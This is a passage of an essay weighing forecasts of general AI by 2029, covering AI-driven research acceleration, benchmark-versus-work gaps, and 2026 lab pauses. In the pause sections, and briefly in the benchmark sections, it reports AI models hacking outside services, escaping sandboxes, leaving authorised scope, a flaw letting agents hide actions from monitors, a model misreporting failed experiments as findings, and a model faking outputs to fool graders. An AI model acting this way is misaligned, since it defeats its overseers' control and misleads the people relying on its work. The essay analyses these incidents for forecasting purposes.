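If Anthropic's progress has settled at 1.7 times its natural pace, general AI will arrive sooner, but there won't be an explosion, which would require each improvement in AI to make the next one arrive faster. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, published in METR's *Notes* in July, discusses a new economic model of this feedback between AI and AI research.

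In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then have two opposite effects. They let the same chips do more research, which speeds up the next improvement, but they also use up some of the easier discoveries, which slows it down. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is larger.

A rough example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that research staff double each year while computing power for experiments grows fourfold. If the two matter equally, total research effort grows by a factor of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. Suppose also that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, the rate Whitfill and his co-authors used in their work on compute slowdowns. If that pace stays constant despite the extra effort, each 3.5-fold improvement must make further progress about 2.8 times as hard, which means each doubling of efficiency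 makes it about 1.8 times as hard.

If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms allows twice as many AI researchers to run. By the square-root rule, this makes research only 1.4 times as fast, while further progress becomes 1.8 times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes about a quarter longer than the last, so the acceleration fades.

But a better algorithm may make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If doubling efficiency were therefore worth four times as much research labour, the pace would rise by a factor of two, the square root of four. That is more than 1.8, so each doubling would take about 11% less time than the one before. In this example, the time per doubling would stay constant if each doubling were worth a little over three times as much labour.

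The threshold of three depends on an invented growth rate for staff, and giving computing power a different weight would change it considerably. Still, the example shows that anyone predicting an explosion needs to establish that AI researchers will improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research, even if they already do all the work. Self-reported uplift doubled within a few months, which suggests that they might, but the figures come from the same emoji polls that METR distrusts.

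METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and it thinks there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. So far, AI mostly assists people there. METR was told that fully autonomous contributions play a small part, though there were signs that they would soon matter more. McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The process is still delayed wherever it needs people to make decisions.

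This could change quickly. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's measurements of how much research its AI does. If the trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The trend may flatten as the remaining tasks get harder, especially if they need judgement. But if Todd is right, Anthropic will find out well before the end of 2029 whether the feedback sustains itself.

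More chips could also keep progress accelerating for a while even if the condition fails. This acceleration would depend on the supply of money and hardware, so it would not be a software-only explosion, but it would make general AI by 2029 more likely.

### The doubters' case

Even if Anthropic's scores have risen faster, AI may not be the reason. AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, such as o1, and for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. So a new training method, developed mostly by people, can produce an acceleration at least as large as the one METR measured.

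Anthropic was also late to reasoning models, releasing its first in February 2025, nearly a year into METR's baseline period. That could be one reason the earlier pace looks slow. It explains less convincingly why the scores rose faster again after October 2025, when Anthropic had already been selling reasoning models for eight months. Another improvement in training might explain that, and outsiders cannot rule it out because of the redactions.

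A better test might be whether useful discoveries are coming faster, since a company can tune a model to a benchmark more easily than it can fake a new algorithm. In August Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR began comparing public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time. Such records can be good evidence about fields in which people publish, but they can reveal much less about Anthropic, which redacted most of METR's best evidence because it didn't want rivals to copy what it had learned.

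Ramez Naam found, as described earlier, that the length of the tasks AI can handle at OpenAI grew slowly between June and October. If AI were about to take over research, one would expect that length to grow quickly. His finding is the doubters' best evidence because it comes from a laboratory's real work and doesn't depend on the AECI.

This finding is compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research without taking on longer projects. The researcher who used to skip experiments needed help with jobs that took a day or two. An AI that reliably does hundreds of those jobs could change the pace of a laboratory even if it could not run a month-long project by itself. Removing people from the process would take more than that, and Naam's data give some reason to think that this last step will be slower than Anthropic's charts suggest.

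## Whether success on tests carries over to real work

Forecasts of general AI by 2029 rely heavily on tests with clear instructions and checkable answers. The forecasters expect an AI that improves on these tests to improve at messy work too, where nobody has written down exactly what the client wants and some mistakes only show up months later. People who expect general AI in the 2040s or later tend to think that tests leave out a large part of most jobs. In 2026 there is clearly still a gap between how AI does on tests and how it does at real work, but the gap has shrunk fast on the best test made from real jobs.

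Definitions of AGI differ in whether they require AI to do real work or only to pass tests. OpenAI's charter and the LEAP panel both require AI to outperform people at their actual jobs. An automated coder only has to do the real programming work at an AI company, and a superhuman AI researcher has to do real research. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI is a list of exams, so a system could meet it without doing any job. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a definition in between, which is AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, but notes that the definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

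### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial of AI at work is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

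In August 2025 METR started again with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the time by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, but both results were consistent with AI making no difference.

Expressed as uplift, these results are 1.2x and 1.04x. METR considers them too low because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

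An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If she keeps three of the tasks that suit AI out of the experiment, the remaining seven fall from 70 hours to 54, and the measured saving is 23%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

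A survey doesn't require anybody to give up AI, but it relies on people to judge their own productivity. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged themselves in the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR found public examples of work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. That is another reason to be wary of the 12x uplift that Anthropic's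 employees report.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a company's records instead. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

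Some of that growth may have had other causes. In their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI at April's level of use. Two stricter methods put the average gain since each developer started using AI at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods are too strict because they miss gains that grow as people use AI more.

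By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. So AI can write nearly all of a company's code while output only doubles, or rises by half. One reason is that somebody still has to review the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But AI helped much less with old code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance.

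This company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would get. He and colleagues also point out that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

### Tests made from real jobs

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

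In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in an index that the Center for AI Safety helped create. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, held by Claude Fable 5. On 10 November it was 41.3%, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The center says the score is doubling every three months.

A percentage can't keep doubling past 100, so the odds (successes divided by failures) are a better measure to extrapolate. They rose about 27-fold in just over a year, from about 0.026 to about 0.7. At that pace, the score would reach 90% around September 2027 and 99% around the middle of 2028. At half that pace, it would reach 90% in mid-2028 and 99% at the end of 2029.

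These dates depend heavily on a single model. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Some of the earlier improvement came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, five times the original limit. At that price, a client who also had to pay for failed attempts might not have saved any money.

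Even so, the score has risen so far in a year that progress on tests seems to have some connection to paid work. A better objection to the index is that it leaves out the hardest parts of many jobs, including physical work, projects that require talking to the client and work whose results take a long time to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this index and two similar tests, and concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

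Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work supports them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks the organisation does regularly and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

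In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The model that now satisfies clients on 41% of freelance projects still can't do a research organisation's routine work unsupervised. A likely reason is that a freelance brief contains nearly everything the worker needs, while an employee has to know what colleagues want and notice when a result makes no sense.

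A model that scores 65% may still be close to automating the work, because the time saved can rise from little to nearly all once its output no longer needs correcting. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A superhuman AI researcher would need the kind of judgement that Astra lacked in its experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested this judgement by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

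This is the most direct evidence against expecting automated researchers soon, but it covers only two papers and dates from July, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out. Six days may also be too short, since the original researchers presumably spent much longer on their own answers. Repeating the test with the latest models and a few dozen papers would be very informative.

### When better scores mislead

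OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on office tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which sells data to AI companies, has compared results on the public tasks with results on its own extended version:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

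Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score. But Fable 5 was last of the five on the public tasks and first on Mercor's, so the public scores seem to reflect something besides ability at office work, perhaps how much practice each model had on similar tasks.

A newer model can also be worse at office work than its predecessor. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of GDPval in September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten by a wide margin at ARC Prize's games. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, a 45-point deficit means losing about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took only 24 turns per task while Sol took 45.

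AI graders can also overrate newer models. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, when humans had given it 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which a grader could notice only by opening the crude 3D model. Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. Scores from AI graders therefore deserve less trust as models improve, unless people check a sample of them.

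### Why 95% isn't enough, and why it may be

If a single mistake ruins a 20-step job, an AI with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right finishes the job only 36% of the time. LeCun's argument about compounding errors uses the same arithmetic. To finish 90% of such jobs, the AI would have to get 99.5% of the steps right. An AI can therefore do well on short exercises and still be too unreliable to use for long jobs, which is why METR also reports a time horizon at an 80% success rate.

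This calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can correct its mistakes. Suppose it checks every step, catches four out of five mistakes, and redoes any step that fails the check until it passes. About 1% of steps then end up wrong, and the AI's chance of finishing the job rises from 36% to 81%, even though it is no better at doing each step the first time.

Like Google's operating system project, results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, suggest that agents already recover from many of their mistakes. The test's 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that they take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous version, and that most involve moving information between several applications. An agent that got 95% of steps right and never recovered from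 a mistake would almost never finish a task that long. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 can include partial credit, so Astra may have finished fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, but probably still far more than it could have without correcting its mistakes.

Results from the Remote Labor Index also don't fit the simple calculation. If independent mistakes were the main problem, AI would fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that it doesn't. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The kind of work seems to matter more than the number of steps. This makes it harder to extend METR's time horizons from programming to all office work, because a task's length is a poor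 guide to whether AI can do it.

An AI can correct only the mistakes it recognises. A program crash is easy to recognise, but stairs in the wrong place on a floor plan are harder to spot. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index improved the results, but the AI grader that missed many faults in finished projects shows that a second AI can miss many of the same mistakes as the first.

Scattered mistakes are also a bigger problem for an employer than predictable ones. On a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt would be 62.5% if it always failed the same questions and about 91% if it were equally likely to fail any of them, so the five-attempt figure alone doesn't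 show whether Astra's mistakes are predictable or scattered.

### What adoption says about ability

Most programmers already use AI. A paper by He and colleagues cites a 2026 figure of over 70% using it daily, and a Google report that put adoption at 90% in 2025. But people may use a tool because their employer requires it. Shopify has told employees it expects them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. Companies can also trust AI too early. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte gave government clients in Australia and Canada two reports full of fabrications (Fortune, 2026).

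Slow adoption is equally weak evidence that AI can't do the work. The company that He and colleagues studied wanted to use AI and could afford it, but still took ten months to double its output. Most organisations are less keen, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, many would have to change their rules and habits first. Figures on the economic effects of AI in 2026 therefore mostly reflect older models and are weak evidence of what Fable 5.2 could do.

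Demand for freelancers may respond faster, because a client can just not post the next job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in this being good news for freelancers. The findings are consistent with AI taking over the simplest jobs while people do larger ones with its help, but the budget figures leave out jobs that clients never posted because AI did them.

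A more useful measure would be how much of AI's work companies use without anybody checking it. By that measure, the company in He and colleagues' study seems to have made a lot of progress, since about a third of its pull requests no longer get any human review. But its reviewers had twice as much to read as before, so they may have stopped checking for lack of time rather than because they trusted the code.

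## Whether the competitors will slow down on purpose

The forecasts with the earliest dates for general AI describe what would happen if everyone kept going at full speed. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi, who takes similar dates seriously, points out that the laboratories could choose to stop or be forced to. To forecast what will actually happen, you also have to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much time it would add.

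OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, and on 30 November the heads of both companies called for limits on the whole industry. But the pauses in training have lasted only weeks, and a slowdown long enough to matter for 2029 would probably need help from governments, which have so far offered little.

### Taking the "if" out of a forecast

Recall the forecaster who gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If she puts the chance of a serious slowdown at 30%, instead of 50% as before, her overall forecast rises from 40% to 48%:

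0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 42% + 6% = 48%

She still thinks AGI will probably miss the date.

The chance of a slowdown depends a lot on what she counts as serious. If any pause counted, it would be 100%, because there have already been several, but pauses like those would hardly lower the 60%.

One way to estimate the effect of a slowdown is to move the whole forecast later by the length of the delay. Bob, one of the two invented forecasters at the start, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance by the end of 2029. If all work stopped today for two years, his chance for 2029 would fall to the 20% he gave for 2027. If he thinks such a freeze has a 30% chance of happening, his overall chance for 2029 is about 30%.

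The 48% also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, which is doubtful. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 60 of them, AGI would arrive by the date if nobody slowed down. A slowdown happens in 30 of the 100, and where AGI would have been on time, it makes AGI late in two cases out of three. The result depends on where those 30 slowdowns happen:

| | Slowdowns happen at random | 27 of the 30 happen where AGI is close |
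|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, AGI on time | 42 | 33 |
| Slowdown, AGI still on time | 6 | 9 |
| Slowdown makes AGI late | 12 | 18 |
| AGI late anyway | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of AGI by the date | 48% | 42% |

The right-hand column seems more realistic, since most of the pauses in 2026 followed an alarming incident or a jump in the models' abilities. A forecaster who uses the simple formula will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of AGI by the date.

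### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its AI models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then gradually let them resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller runs continued. In a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out the following week.

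Some of the slowdown will continue after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so the same chips do about a sixth less of that work. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and growth at that rate makes up for the loss in about seven weeks.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. It reported the pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

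OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

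Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November customers had GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The longest delay to training is Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted this and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (the work of making AI behave as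 its developers intend), and is moving over 100 more. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that these transfers make this more than a delay. That seems right, since the researchers may stay on their new teams long after January.

Still, if time horizons double every four months, six weeks is only about a third of a doubling. Anthropic will lose less than that, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a note in which Amodei acknowledges this.

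Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause could delay AGI under LEAP's definition, which requires the system to be on sale, but not a superhuman AI researcher, because Anthropic can keep using models it doesn't sell.

### What the companies are asking for

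Amodei first called for the industry to slow down in an essay on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, and has since started working with such evaluators. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI among those who supported the call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among those who disagreed.

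On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which might make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the accord is voluntary.

The November proposals go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

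The speed limits matter most for the shortest forecasts. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If each model helped build the next, a 60-to-90-day wait would allow at most four to six generations a year. That wouldn't rule out AGI by 2029, but it would rule out the fastest scenarios, in which new generations follow each other within weeks. The 14-day wait is much weaker. It exempts work on safety, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety.

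On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, a cap on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose between ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure, though it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

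A shared number would help rivals see whether they were all keeping to a limit. But much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can make a model far better at a job without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of that improvement, which is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other tests too.

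### How much one company can do alone

If a company with a three-month lead stops for a year, the second company finishes first, and the world's first AGI arrives only three months late. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over their Chinese rivals is rarely more than six months to a year. By his figures, even a halt by every American company might delay the first AGI by only a year. That would move a forecast of mid-2028 to mid-2029, still before the deadline.

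This is too pessimistic if the followers depend on the leader. Chinese laboratories learn from American models and have fewer advanced chips, so they might slow down too if the Americans stopped. Export controls that widened the gap would also let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead.

A joint pause avoids much of the problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, describes how one could work. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and the other developers hear about it. They then pause related work too, until adequate precautions are in place. In the simplest version, only public pressure makes developers comply.

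The laboratories don't yet seem to have the information they would need for this. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Common standards would help. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called a week earlier for shared measures of progress and monitoring.

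Outsiders know even less. Tech Trenches points out that they never saw the original November date for pretraining and won't see when it starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1 on 26 October, and because false statements in that filing carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm much more than that, so the new evaluators may matter more than the six-week delay.

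Calls for a slowdown are not evidence that one has begun. ETV Bharat notes that Amodei published his September essay while METR was still examining Anthropic, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, so this wasn't exactly hypocrisy. But Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* fairly criticizes Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, which also encourages them to race. Amodei admits that Anthropic could still influence them to some extent if it were behind.

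Financial pressure could make a long pause difficult, particularly for a company that has just sold shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, after warning investors in its S-1 that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares still rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to his essay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Still, the rise suggests that investors will accept a six-week delay, though they might feel differently about a year.

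### What governments are willing to do

The incidents have made a slowdown easier to argue for. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported AI models doing things in tests that their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling on her colleagues to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

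Trump is the main obstacle in Washington to Amodei's proposals. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that "we have to be careful". Because of his opposition, the proposals seem unlikely to become law soon.

The United States and China have begun talks about AI, but not about the pace of development. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in China in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned this. That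 agreement does not set a limit on training that each side could check.

More voluntary steps may follow soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Its training delay is due to end the same month. Another delay of a few weeks would be unsurprising. A 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the whole field by a year or more looks rather high on present evidence, though a single frightening enough incident could change that. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, less than a year before the deadline. Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrules him, American law is unlikely to slow the laboratories while he is in office.

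## How well short-range predictions about AI have done

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by either date or for decades afterward.

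In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions like these. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and also resembled predictions that had already failed. A date 20 years away is near enough to be exciting, but the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check it. The sample was small, however. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions, of very mixed quality, by 2018.

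The same paper compares 19 surveys, the oldest from 1972. Most of their combined answers fell between 2035 and 2050, but those from surveys held after 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. Somebody who extended that trend in mid-2022 would have expected the dates to keep getting later. But after ChatGPT came out that November, forecasters started moving their dates earlier.

Unlike Simon's, today's forecasts of AGI by 2029 rely on things people can measure, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Forecasters have been predicting those measurements for several years, and the dates for many of their predictions have now passed.

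### Marking a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance isn't simply wrong if it doesn't happen. Such forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, includes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast's squared error was 0.6², or 0.36. It would have been 0.81 if he had said 90%, and 0.01 if he had said 10%.

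Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards forecasters for saying what they think. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more impressive, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

You can't tell from a few questions whether a forecaster is well calibrated. You need about 90 unrelated questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time. With fewer, luck could easily explain the difference. No set of graded AI predictions described here has that many, so the direction and size of the errors are more informative than anyone's exact score.

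### A survey of people who expected a lot

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the cleanest test, a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran the survey and recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts.

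Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = an engineer's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
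| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks the most impressive of the benchmark forecasts, and it owes a lot to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this already beat the median forecast of the people who had answered before the announcement. Those people had expected that much progress to take more than a year, and it took less than a month. The 40% in the table combines their answers with those of people who had seen o3's result.

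The organisers probably caused part of the error on Cybench. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought AI companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The miss on revenue is harder to excuse. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents, though more excited about AI than almost anyone else, expected revenue only to double or triple. It grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been far too low even with the correct starting figure.

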